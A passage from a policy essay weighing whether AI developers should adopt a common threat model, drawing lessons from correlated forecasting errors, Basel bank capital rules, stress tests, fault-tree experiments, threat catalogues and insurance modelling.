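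Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula for correlated estimates, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

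This probably exaggerates the similarity, because both errors in each pair include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 1, and half the questions turn out yes. Both will be too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no, so their errors will have a correlation of 0.75 even though their guesses are unrelated. This baseline would be lower for models that know something about the answers, so some of the 0.77 probably reflects real similarity, but we can't tell how much from the published figure. Spiro also didn't adjust for some questions being harder than others, which Jo and colleagues showed can account for much apparent agreement.

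In the same study, all three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their errors also varied by topic much as those of Metaculus's human forecasters did before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87. That correlation covers only five topics and could be due to chance. If it holds up, AI systems would add little where human analysts already share a bias, because the systems learned from what people wrote.

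The coding experiment is better evidence that different companies' models make the same mistakes, because its programs could be checked against correct answers and its models were newer. But solving geometry problems is very different from imagining how a criminal might use an AI system. No one has yet asked several AI models to write threat models separately and counted the pathways that all of them missed.

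### Applying the results to AI threat models

The hospital results suggest that the 0.2 chance of missing a pathway assumed in the earlier examples may be too low. Each antibiotic team missed 33 of the 50 failures on the other's list, or 66 per cent. If five developers each independently missed a pathway with that probability, all five would miss it about one time in eight (0.66⁵ ≈ 0.125), compared with about one time in 3,000 at 0.2. A single shared model of the same quality would miss it two times in three.

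AI developers may do better than the hospital teams. Their threat modellers can work for months instead of hours, and they look for a few routes to catastrophe rather than every slip in a routine. A severe pathway should be harder to overlook than a clerical error, though there was little evidence of this in the London teams' lists of serious risks. But developers read one another's frameworks and may consult the same few experts, so they are probably less independent than the students of 1986, who were on opposite coasts of the United States.

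The exact ratios from the software experiments shouldn't carry over to threat models, because they depend on programs that fail very rarely and on a vote that lets two wrong programs overrule a right one. Developers who pool their lists don't need a majority. In Ron and colleagues' data, 68 per cent of three-program groups never failed when they voted, but 92 per cent contained at least one program that never failed. Accepting a discovery from any one team would give developers the benefit of a single good program like that, provided the other teams recognised that it was right.

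Recognising a good suggestion is harder without evidence of actual harm. At the hospitals, incident reports exposed the missed doses, and at the London service, investigations of past incidents had already pointed to the risks between services. Developers could similarly check a threat model for the payments gang against real frauds. They have few records of actual harm from AI-assisted biological weapons or loss of control, so a pathway that every team overlooked could stay off their lists for years.

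## What did banking learn from standard and internal risk models?

Bank regulators have tried both shared and separate risk models, the two options AI developers might choose between. In 1988 they gave large banks a single formula for measuring risk. From 1996 they let banks replace parts of it with their own models, and since 2017 they have been limiting those models. Banks also keep records of which borrowers failed to repay, so researchers can compare a model's estimates with what happened.

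### One set of loans, two capital ratios

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. When loans go bad, capital absorbs the losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators set a minimum amount of capital that depends on how risky the bank's assets are. Each asset has a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier assets. Multiplying each asset by its weight and adding up the results gives the bank's risk-weighted assets. The capital ratio is capital divided by that total, and the basic minimum is 8 per cent.

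Suppose a bank has lent $1,000 million to companies and has $60 million of capital. Under a standardised approach, the regulator writes the risk formula and every bank applies it. In this example, the formula gives company loans a weight of 100 per cent. Under an internal-model approach, the bank builds its own model, which its supervisor approves, and the model gives the same loans an average weight of 60 per cent.

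| | Standardised approach | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Average risk weight | 100% | 60% |
| Risk-weighted assets | $1,000 million | $600 million |
| Capital ratio with $60 million of capital | 6% | 10% |
| Capital needed for a ratio of 8% | $80 million | $48 million |

With the same loans and capital, the bank breaks the rules under one method and passes comfortably under the other. It has a reason to prefer the lower weight. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so a bank that can finance its loans with less capital usually makes more profit on that capital.

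### From fixed weights to an output floor

The rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose agreements each country writes into its own law. Its 1988 agreement, Basel I, sorted assets into a few groups with weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 per cent, which determined how much capital a bank had to hold against them. Banks had to hold as much capital against a loan to a thriving manufacturer as against the same size loan to a company close to failure. As Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) recount in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, critics soon complained that this encouraged banks to pick the riskier of two loans in the same group, because it paid more interest and needed no extra capital.

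In 1996 the Committee allowed banks to use internal models to set capital for their trading. These models estimate value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank should exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* explains that capital equal to VaR may not protect a bank through a long or severe fall in prices, even if VaR is measured perfectly, so regulators multiply it by a scaling factor. With a factor of three, the usual minimum, a bank with a VaR of $2 million needs $6 million of capital.

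Basel II, which the Committee agreed in 2004 and Germany introduced in 2007, extended internal models to loans. A bank estimates the borrower's chance of default within a year, the share of the loan it would then lose, the amount the borrower would owe at that point and how long the loan will run. If the chance of default is 1 per cent and the bank would lose 40 per cent of a $1 million loan, its expected loss is $4,000. The Committee's formula turns the four estimates into a risk weight. In a simpler version, banks estimate only the chance of default and use standard values for the rest.

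German banks had to show supervisors that they had used a risk model internally for at least three years before calculating their capital requirements with it, and they had to check it against actual defaults every year. But Behn and colleagues note that many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which is a lot for any supervisor to inspect.

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed the final part of Basel III, its response to the 2007–2009 financial crisis. The Committee's *Basel III*, a summary of the package, says the Committee's analyses had found "a worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets. The package restricted internal models and added an output floor. According to the Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*, a bank's modelled total of risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent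 of the total under the standardised approach. The Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* (2017) notes that this limits the capital a bank can save by using its own models to 27.5 per cent.

In the example, the model's total of $600 million is below the floor of $725 million, so the bank must use $725 million. Its capital ratio falls from 10 per cent to 8.3 per cent, and it needs $58 million of capital instead of $48 million.

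A bank at the floor gains nothing by making its model more optimistic, since totals of $600 million and $400 million both become $725 million. But its model also stops influencing which loans it makes. For every $100 it lends to a company, its risk-weighted assets rise by $72.50, whether its model gives the loan a weight of 20 or 90 per cent. These banks therefore face the same incentive that critics disliked in Basel I. The floor also applies only to the total, so a bank can still greatly understate the risk of some loans if its other assets keep the total high enough.

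### Same borrowers, different estimates

Before the Basel Committee agreed on the floor, it needed to know whether capital ratios differed because banks held different assets or because they measured the same assets differently. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights for credit to differences in what the banks held, and the rest to the practices of banks and their supervisors.

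To isolate those practices, the Committee asked 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions to rate a common set of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank rated only the borrowers it had lent to, so that its answers would be the estimates it used in practice.

The banks mostly ranked borrowers in the same order of risk, but they disagreed about how risky each one was. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of how much of a loan they would lose in a default spanned a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. One bank might expect to lose 20 per cent of a loan and another 50 per cent. Because the Committee's formula makes capital proportional to this share, the second bank would need 2.5 times as much capital for the same loan.

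The Committee estimated the effect on whole banks by assuming that each reported a capital ratio of 10 per cent and replacing its risk weights with the group median. The ratio moved by less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, and by as much as two for the outliers. A change of two points is enough to matter to a bank near its minimum ratio, though the calculation assumes that each bank treated the sampled borrowers as it treated the rest of its portfolio.

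Scarce data explain part of the spread. Governments and very large banks rarely default, so few banks had useful records of the losses. Some outlier banks had borrowed figures from their loans to medium-sized companies, and others had adjusted their estimates by expert judgement. Many banks gave nearly every borrower in a class the same loss figure, but the figure differed from bank to bank. The Committee warned that an outlier wasn't necessarily wrong.

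Exercises on trading gave similar results. The Basel Committee published one with 15 banks in January 2013 and a second in December, with 17 banks and 42 hypothetical portfolios, some containing complex products. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the banks' capital requirements was between 24 and 30 per cent of the mean.

The Committee then recalculated every bank's VaR using the same length of data, scaling method and way of finding the percentile. The variation fell by only about a third. The rest came from the banks' own calculations of past gains and losses on portfolios that were supposed to be identical. Even if AI developers share numerical assumptions, their risk estimates might therefore be much less comparable than expected if each developer still applies those assumptions to data it has produced itself.

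A floor can have the same weakness if banks use their own estimates to calculate it. For this reason, the charge that served as a floor for one complex class of trades varied more between banks than any of the models it was meant to limit.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, repeats this kind of exercise every year. Its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks, all the EU banks with internal models for market risk. It measures dispersion as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the banks' estimates, divided by the sum of the two quartiles. For VaR, this figure averaged 14 per cent, down from 27 per cent in 2021. At 14 per cent, a quarter of the banks might estimate a VaR below $86 million and a quarter above $114 million. For a more complex measure that covers defaults and downgrades, the figure was 43 per cent, so the upper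 quartile was about 2.5 times the lower one.

Banks' results also differed because they interpreted instructions differently. In 2024, the variation between banks in the starting value of some currency contracts was 19 per cent, although that value should leave little room for judgement. The EBA clarified how to record one type of contract, and a year later the variation was 3 per cent. Two AI developers could get different results from a common test for the same reason.

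Repeated exercises like these can make banks' answers more alike, but they don't show whether the answers are right. Banks could agree closely and all hold too little capital. In 2013, the Committee did not try to identify the correct level of risk.

### Did banks understate their risks?

Behn and colleagues could check banks' risk estimates against what happened to the borrowers because Germany's central bank records both in its register of large loans. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 applied to use internal models. These were the largest banks, and they made about half of the loans.

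Banks that adopted internal models moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve each set of models. So for several years, a company could have loans from two of these banks, one in a portfolio that had moved and one in a portfolio that had not. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but the estimate affected how much capital the bank had to hold only where the portfolio had moved.

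When banks assessed the same company in the same year, risk estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that didn't. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. This comparison controls for the company's condition, and further tests controlled for differences between banks.

The estimates were also too low compared with actual defaults, especially for the loans that banks called safest:

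| Loans by the bank's own estimate of default | How many times higher actual defaults were | Capital needed per €100, by the bank's estimate | Capital needed per €100, by actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second safest | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third safest | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Riskiest | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In the safest group, banks estimated that about 6 borrowers in 10,000 would default, and about 53 did. Banks also gained most from underestimating defaults in this group, because the formula cuts required capital most steeply when the estimated chance of default is already low. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the banks' capital requirements for the part of these loans without collateral by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

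An unexpected recession alone wouldn't explain why the banks' estimates were too low for loans under their models but not for loans still under the standardised approach. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under their models, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did, as one would expect if the capital savings from low estimates influenced them.

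The gap came mostly from loans that banks made after the reform. Estimates for existing customers didn't change when a portfolio moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud, but suggest they had less reason to record unfavourable "soft" information, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. A supervisor could approve the model without any way of knowing what staff had left out of it.

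The study found less understatement for companies that also had a rating from an outside agency, probably because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the agency's. This evidence is weak, since only 0.1 per cent of the companies had such a rating. Understatement was much worse in the advanced version of the approach, where banks estimate more of the quantities themselves.

The study covers one country, loans of at least €1.5 million and the years up to 2012, before the current limits on models. Behn and colleagues cite three other studies that found the same pattern elsewhere. They acknowledge rival explanations, including supervisors who were too close to the banks. Under any of these explanations, the banks would still have held less capital than the rules intended.

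### The case for risk sensitivity

Defenders of internal models usually argue that a common formula can't separate good loans from bad ones. BBVA Research (2017), part of a large Spanish bank, accepted that making banks' risk-weighted assets comparable was a valid aim but warned that rules designed to do so may become less sensitive to risk.

Suppose a bank can lend $100 to a solid company for a yearly profit of 80 cents, or to a shaky one for $2, both after expected losses. If both loans have a weight of 100 per cent, each needs $8 of capital. The solid loan returns 10 per cent on that capital and the shaky one 25 per cent, so the bank prefers the shaky company. If an accurate model gives the loans weights of 30 and 150 per cent, they need $2.40 and $12 of capital. Then the solid loan returns 33 per cent and the shaky one 17 per cent.

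Banks benefit from this argument, but regulators also accepted it when they wrote Basel II. The German data support part of it. Banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to those that didn't, and the increase was larger for companies with a low estimated chance of default, as regulators had hoped. These were also the companies whose risk the banks understated most. The argument depends on banks estimating risk accurately, which they had a reason not to do.

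### When one rule moves every bank

A common formula gives every bank the same incentives, including unintended ones. Roberta Romano, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that this helped to spread the financial crisis. According to her paper *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019), the Basel rules made it advantageous for banks around the world to hold securitised assets (securities backed by pools of loans such as mortgages).

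A bank that holds $100 of assets with a weight of 50 per cent needs $4 of capital. If it replaces them with securities that are backed by similar loans but have a weight of 20 per cent, it needs $1.60. If the regulator has set the 20 per cent weight too low, it has made the same mistake for every bank under the rule.

One part of this market was short-term debt backed by such assets. Romano reports that in January 2007, just before the crisis, commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of it in US dollars, of which $412 billion came from banks outside the United States. When American homeowners with poor credit began to default, lenders couldn't tell which banks held the bad loans and stopped lending to many banks at once.

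The rules were one cause among several. Banks were also losing business to other lenders, governments were loosening other restrictions, and much of the market lay outside bank regulation. Romano acknowledges that nobody knows for sure why securitisation grew. Her claim that more varied rules would have limited the damage is plausible but hard to test, because there is no comparable world in which countries set different weights.

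In an earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2013), she proposes keeping the Basel rules as a common base but letting countries depart from them. Other countries would review each departure, watch its effects and stop it if it increased the danger to the whole system. She adds that regulators could learn by comparing how different rules perform, which they can't do if every country has the same rule.

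A second objection is that banks which measure risk in similar ways will try to sell the same assets at the same time, as the economist Avinash Persaud argued in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000). When prices become more volatile, the banks' risk estimates rise, the banks sell to get back within their limits, and their selling makes prices more volatile still. Jon Danielsson and co-authors made a related criticism in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001). They pointed out that VaR models treat market risk as if it came from outside the banks, when the banks' own reactions create part of it.

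Suppose five banks each hold $100 million of the same bonds, and each must sell half of them in any month when its risk model's estimate doubles. If each bank has its own model, and each estimate doubles independently in one month out of five, the banks together sell an average of $50 million a month, and all five sell in the same month about once in 3,000 months. If they share one model whose estimate doubles just as often, the average is the same, but all five sell together in one month out of five, putting $250 million of bonds on the market when the most likely buyers are also selling.

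As with the five developers, assuming that the banks' models are independent exaggerates the benefit of having separate ones. All the banks see the same market prices, so risk estimates from even quite different models will often rise together. Banks that hold the same assets may also sell together whatever models they use. The simulated insurers that relied on one risk model were more prone to fail together, but no one has isolated the effect of shared models in a real financial crisis.

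In its December 2013 report, the Basel Committee called some diversity in modelling desirable, because banks that all modelled in the same way could create additional instability. It also recommended narrowing the choices banks have when they build their models. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, had criticised Basel III for ignoring the danger of the largest banks resembling one another and working in the same global markets. Goodhart was also one of Danielsson's co-authors in 2001.

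### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The Committee originally planned to phase in the output floor from 50 per cent in January 2022 to 72.5 per cent in January 2027, according to the Dutch bank ING. No major jurisdiction has kept to those dates.

In the United States, regulators proposed a controversial version of Basel III in 2023. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies withdrew it and issued three new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that the text has no deadline for banks to comply, which makes it hard for risk teams to get money to prepare. On 30 September the Federal Reserve (2026) also finalised changes to its stress tests, which set another part of large banks' capital requirements.

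The American proposals also show how a common formula can steer banks. In the opinion article *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, Wiener (2026) expects the proposals to improve the returns on home loans and bring banks back into a market they had pulled back from. Regulators may want that, but if the new risk weights turned out to be too low, many banks would have made the same mistake at once.

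The European Union has moved faster on lending than on trading. Its version of the final package began to apply in January 2025, with a floor that starts at 50 per cent and reaches 72.5 per cent in 2030. In June 2025, the European Commission postponed the new trading rules for a second time, to January 2027. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, announced in January 2025 that it would delay its version of the package until January 2027, when the floor should already have been fully in place everywhere.

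### Which lessons carry over to AI?

AI developers, like banks, have an incentive to understate risk. A bank saves capital with every small cut in its risk estimate, whereas a developer usually gains only if the cut takes its estimate below a threshold. If a developer has promised to add safeguards when its system adds $400,000 a year to fraud losses, and its honest estimate is $420,000, it can avoid them by understating that figure by about 5 per cent. A developer with an honest estimate of $100,000 has no such incentive. An auditor should therefore be most suspicious of results just below a threshold.

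Such a pattern would be much harder to find in AI developers' numbers than it was in Germany, where Behn and colleagues could examine more than 200,000 records of loans under the banks' own models. A dozen developers releasing a few models a year will never produce that much evidence. Developers can also leave out "soft" information, such as an engineer's unease about a test, without changing the approved method.

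The greatest difference between bank lending and catastrophic AI risk is how easily estimates can be checked against outcomes. If a bank estimates that 6 in 10,000 borrowers will default and the true figure is 53, anyone with records of 10,000 such loans can see the mistake within a year. With only 100 loans, there is a 59 per cent chance that nobody defaults and the mistake stays hidden (0.9947¹⁰⁰). Mistakes about catastrophic AI risk are far harder to detect. If a developer puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year when it is really 1 in 100, there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing will have happened after ten years. An observer would have to wait about 300 years to be 95 per cent sure of seeing even one disaster.

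AI developers have few records of harm from AI-assisted biological weapons or loss of control, so their position is closer to that of banks estimating losses on loans to governments. The 2013 estimates varied most for these loans, for which banks had to use judgement in place of data.

Those banks agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky each one was. If AI developers resemble them, they may be able to agree on which of two systems is more dangerous but not on whether either has crossed a threshold. That would be awkward for safety frameworks, which require action when risk reaches a certain level, regardless of how systems rank.

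AI developers could easily copy the 2013 exercises because they don't require a record of losses. Several developers could estimate the harm from the same hypothetical system, and the spread of their answers would show how much the estimates depend on method. It would also show which developers are outliers, but not whose estimates are right.

AI developers could also copy banking's output floor. Suppose the standard scenario estimates that a system adds $500,000 a year to fraud losses, but the developer's own model estimates $300,000. With a floor of 72.5 per cent of the standard estimate, the developer would have to use $362,500. If it had promised to act at $350,000, it would have to add safeguards despite its own lower estimate. The floor would limit how far a developer could understate the risk from a pathway that the standard includes.

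A floor would do nothing about a pathway that the standard leaves out. In the earlier example, one system added $900,000 a year through telephone fraud, which the shared scenario didn't cover. The standard figure for that pathway would be zero, so a floor set at 72.5 per cent of it would also be zero. A floor protects against developers who are too optimistic about known dangers, but somebody else has to find the unknown ones.

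Romano's argument about steering applies to AI better than Persaud's argument about selling. A common test would give every developer a reason to work on the same safeguards. If it covered only written messages to payments clerks, all five might make their systems refuse to write them and spend little on preventing the misuse of synthetic voices. Criminals would then switch to phone calls, much as banks moved into assets with low risk weights. But developers don't hold assets that lose value when their rivals sell, so one developer's mistake doesn't directly make another's worse. The closest equivalent to banks all selling at once would be criminals finding the same gap in every system at once.

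The slow pace of reform in banking may be the most serious warning for a common AI threat model. Romano points out that regulators must keep updating rules as financial products change, and that this is very hard when many countries have to agree on each revision. Nine years after the Committee settled on the output floor, the United States still has no date for its new rules. Banks have mostly gone on making the same kinds of loans in that time, whereas AI developers can release several generations of systems within a year. A common threat model that took even two years to revise would probably describe dangers from systems that few people still used.

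## Does a required model crowd out original analysis?

An outdated common threat model would do limited damage if developers kept searching for harms on their own, but critics fear that they would search less. Developers may not notice what a required model leaves out, may put their effort into whatever an overseer checks, and may gradually lose the staff and skills to build a model themselves. These problems need different remedies. For example, a section for "other harms" might help a team that has overlooked a gap, but not a company that no longer has the staff to write it.

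### Do people notice what a list leaves out?

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that won't start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. They showed the full tree to 93 students and gave two smaller groups a version with three of the six main branches missing. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch shown. They told the students that the main branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

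A student who noticed the gaps would have moved the missing branches' share into "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report how far the students did so. They also report a repeat of the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. The last column shows the share that "other" should have received, judging by the estimates of people who saw the full tree:

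| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share that belonged there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 8% | 8% |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6% | 6% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics moved about 40 per cent of the missing share into "other", compared with 16 per cent for the students who saw the same tree, though Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, people who knew more about the subject also made smaller errors but still didn't adjust fully.

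Suppose an AI developer divides 100 days of testing according to how much harm it expects from each pathway. If the standard threat model had gaps as large as those in the mechanics' tree, and the developer's staff were as alert to them as the mechanics were, they would spend 22 days on unlisted harms when they should spend 44.

In a second study, people who saw a tree with missing branches also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. This result is more worrying for threat models because a team that overlooks the invoice-paying agent may not only put too much work into the other pathways, but also underestimate the total risk and release a system it would otherwise have held back.

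The experiment was far from real threat modelling. The mechanics judged the size of "other" instead of searching for what was missing, and a paid team with months to work might do better. The right answers in the table also come from people's estimates, not repair records. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations for the effect, including availability (people don't think of causes they can't see) and credibility (how much they trust what they are shown). If trust plays a part, people might be more likely to miss gaps in a regulator's official list than in a psychologist's diagram.

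Bronk and Jacoby (2016), in *Uncertainty and the Dangers of Monocultures in Regulation, Analysis, and Practice*, argue similarly that common rules give whole industries shared blind spots by "constraining how we think as well as homogenizing how we act". Their argument is mainly theoretical, and they accept that some common rules are essential. They object most where nobody can know the best practice in advance, as with most of the catastrophes in AI threat models.

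### Experiments in which catalogues helped

A list can also remind people of dangers they would have missed. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) tested this with air traffic management professionals, who assessed the security of a remotely operated control tower. Staff in such a tower would direct aircraft at a distant airport using cameras.

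Fifteen people from Italian air traffic companies each worked alone over two days. Five security specialists had no threat catalogue, while four other specialists and six people without security expertise each had one of two. One was a 155-page list of 32 threats written for air traffic management, and the other was a general German catalogue of 621 threats in about 2,500 pages. Independent industry experts then rated each participant's proposed threats and countermeasures from 1 to 5.

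De Gramatica and colleagues reported that non-specialists with a catalogue did work of the same quality as specialists without one. A fuller analysis later weakened this claim, because with six people in one group and five in the other, the tests could not establish either that the groups differed or that they were equivalent. In the same analysis, specialists with a catalogue got higher ratings than specialists without one, for both threats and countermeasures. That comparison involved only nine people, but it counts against the idea that a catalogue always makes experts lazy.

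In a companion experiment, 18 master's students worked in pairs on the same tower. The pairs with the short catalogue did about as well as those with the long one, but considered their catalogue more useful. No pair worked without a catalogue, so the experiment can't show whether either catalogue helped.

Non-specialists looked things up in the catalogues and worried about finding their way around, while specialists valued them as a common vocabulary and as a checklist for confirming that they hadn't forgotten anything. Some experienced analysts said in interviews that a catalogue is most useful after a team has done its own brainstorming. One participant who had no catalogue watched colleagues get lost in the long one and repeatedly come back with the same two or three items. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that even a list of 621 threats can narrow a search.

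The catalogue and fault-tree results are compatible. The experts in the air traffic study rated the threats that people had written down, and nobody measured the threats that every participant had missed. A catalogue could improve the average quality of the work and still draw attention away from threats that it doesn't contain. The participants also used the catalogue as an aid, whereas a company that must complete a standard to get its system approved has a stronger reason to stop at the end of the list.

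### How banks adapted to a repeated test

The Federal Reserve has run stress tests on the largest American banks since 2009, so those banks have had more than a decade to adapt to a required analysis. The Fed estimates how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. The results now help set how much capital each bank must hold, so a bank that does badly has a financial reason to change.

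In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) examined the first four rounds of tests and found that the losses projected in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both. Even a correlation of 0.95 would mean that one year's results accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation between banks the next year, so supervisors would have learned little from the second test. They recommended using a wider variety of hypothetical recessions.

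Predictable results don't prove that banks had learned to game the test. According to American Banker, the results were predictable partly because the Federal Reserve's models and the banks' balance sheets had both become more stable. If a bank makes the same loans as last year and faces a similar hypothetical recession, it should get a similar result. But predictability makes it easier for a bank to see which of its loans will count against it.

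Bräuning and Fillat (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, found that large American banks responded to the tests by cutting back on the types of loan that cause the largest losses in them, and that the banks' portfolios became more alike. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that banks with poor results tended to become more like the banks that had done well. Each bank spread its lending more widely across industries and regions, but in much the same way as the others. Bräuning and Fillat conclude that each bank's contribution to the risk of the whole system increased.

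A bank can become safer while the system becomes riskier. Suppose one bank lends $100 million to farms and another lends $100 million to shopping centres. In a farming slump, farm loans lose 20 per cent of their value, so the first bank loses $20 million and the second loses nothing. If both banks split their lending evenly, each loses $10 million in either a farming or a retail slump. With $15 million of capital each, both would survive a slump that would have ruined one before. With $8 million each, both would fail in a slump that one would have survived.

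In Europe, by contrast, stress tests made banks' portfolios less alike. *Gaming the Test?* (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, 2025) found that banks improved their capital ratios for show shortly before an EU-wide test began, especially the banks that went on to get the lowest scores, and that the resulting differences between portfolios lasted after the tests. The contrast with the United States may arise because test results have less influence on capital requirements in Europe. If so, an AI test that could block a release would probably change developers' behaviour more than one whose results only appeared in a report.

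These studies measure what banks own, which reveals little about how well their analysts think, so they are only indirect evidence that a required model crowds out original analysis. They are relevant because banks put effort where the test rewards it. In *All models are wrong, some are useful*, a blog post about models in insurance, Sandberg (2015) likewise warns that an organisation with strong reasons to check for one kind of error and weak reasons to check for another will become biased. If an AI developer must pass a test with a simulated payments clerk, its managers will want their best fraud specialists working on the clerk. The specialist who would otherwise have studied the invoice-paying agent may never do so.

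### Should an overseer publish its model?

For years the Federal Reserve disclosed only part of the models behind its stress tests. It argued that if banks could see the full models, they would copy them instead of building their own, and might all overlook the same risks. It also feared that banks would adjust their holdings to get better results without becoming safer.

Banks objected to the secrecy. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, argues that the public can't fully understand the results without seeing the models and assumptions. It cites research showing that different modelling assumptions can lead to significantly different results. A bank that disagrees with its result has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument is a good one, because critics can improve a common model only if they can see it.

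In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and asking the public to comment on them, and in September 2026 it finalised changes to its stress tests. Researchers will need several years of results to see whether banks' own models become more like the published ones.

The evidence suggests that secrecy offers limited protection. The banks' portfolios became more alike while the Federal Reserve was still withholding much of its modelling, because a bank could see which banks had done well and imitate them. AI developers could learn from a secret test in the same way. If systems that refuse to write to payments clerks always pass, developers will soon work out what the test measures, even if they never see the simulated clerk. Secrecy would still make it harder for a company to copy the regulator's model instead of developing its own, which was the Federal Reserve's other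 worry.

### When companies stop building their own models

A company that relies on someone else's model for long enough may lose the ability to question it. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* (2015) is the fullest account of this danger. It comes from the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, a group of Oxford academics, insurers, brokers, a regulator and companies that sell risk models.

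Building a model of hurricanes or floods is expensive, so many insurers license one from a specialist company. The working party calls this the "outsourcing of cognition". An insurer that buys its model has less reason to employ people who could build one, and eventually its managers may be unable to criticise the model or work without it. Because only a few companies sell such models, insurers may also trust them more than their quality deserves. The sellers have their own priorities, such as cost and sales.

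The 2011 floods in Thailand showed what such a model can leave out. Catastrophe models estimated the damage to insured buildings, but not the income that companies elsewhere would lose if their suppliers had to close. The floods hit many industrial estates at once, in a country that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. The losses that the models had ignored added to the claims on Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which estimated its liability at £1.4 billion. An insurer with its own modellers might have asked which factories depended on the flooded ones, though there is no guarantee that it would have.

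Even rules that let each insurer use its own model can have a narrowing effect. Under the European Solvency II rules, a regulator must approve an insurer's internal model, and the working party expects three requirements to discourage unusual approaches:

- Approval: regulators may look hardest for errors in models that give results they didn't expect.
- Documentation: an insurer must justify its model to outsiders, which makes it harder to use expert judgement that has little written evidence behind it.
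- Use: the approved model must inform the company's main decisions, which leaves less room for a second model that might disagree.

AI developers would face the same pressures if a regulator had to approve their threat models. A team that suspected a new pathway but had only two odd test results as evidence would struggle to document it to the required standard. It might leave the pathway out of the official model, and then nobody would have to act on it.

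The working party offers reasoned expert opinion and doesn't measure how much skill insurers have lost. It acknowledges that its members' experience leans towards catastrophe modelling in London. But a company can lose skills even if its reports look as thorough as before, so the loss would be hard to measure from outside.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how this can happen with a safety document. The reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had paid the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to do most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. Instead, the people involved assumed that an aircraft with some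 30 years of service must be safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

The Nimrod team failed because it had to produce a document and could do so without much thought, not because it had to follow a common list of hazards. A standard threat model would make thoughtless compliance easier, since it supplies most of the document in advance. Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be shorter and that organisations write them themselves, with the people who operate the equipment, instead of handing the job to consultants. An AI developer that bought a ready-made threat model from the same supplier as its rivals would be outsourcing the work he wanted organisations to do themselves.

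### Which companies would gain from a requirement?

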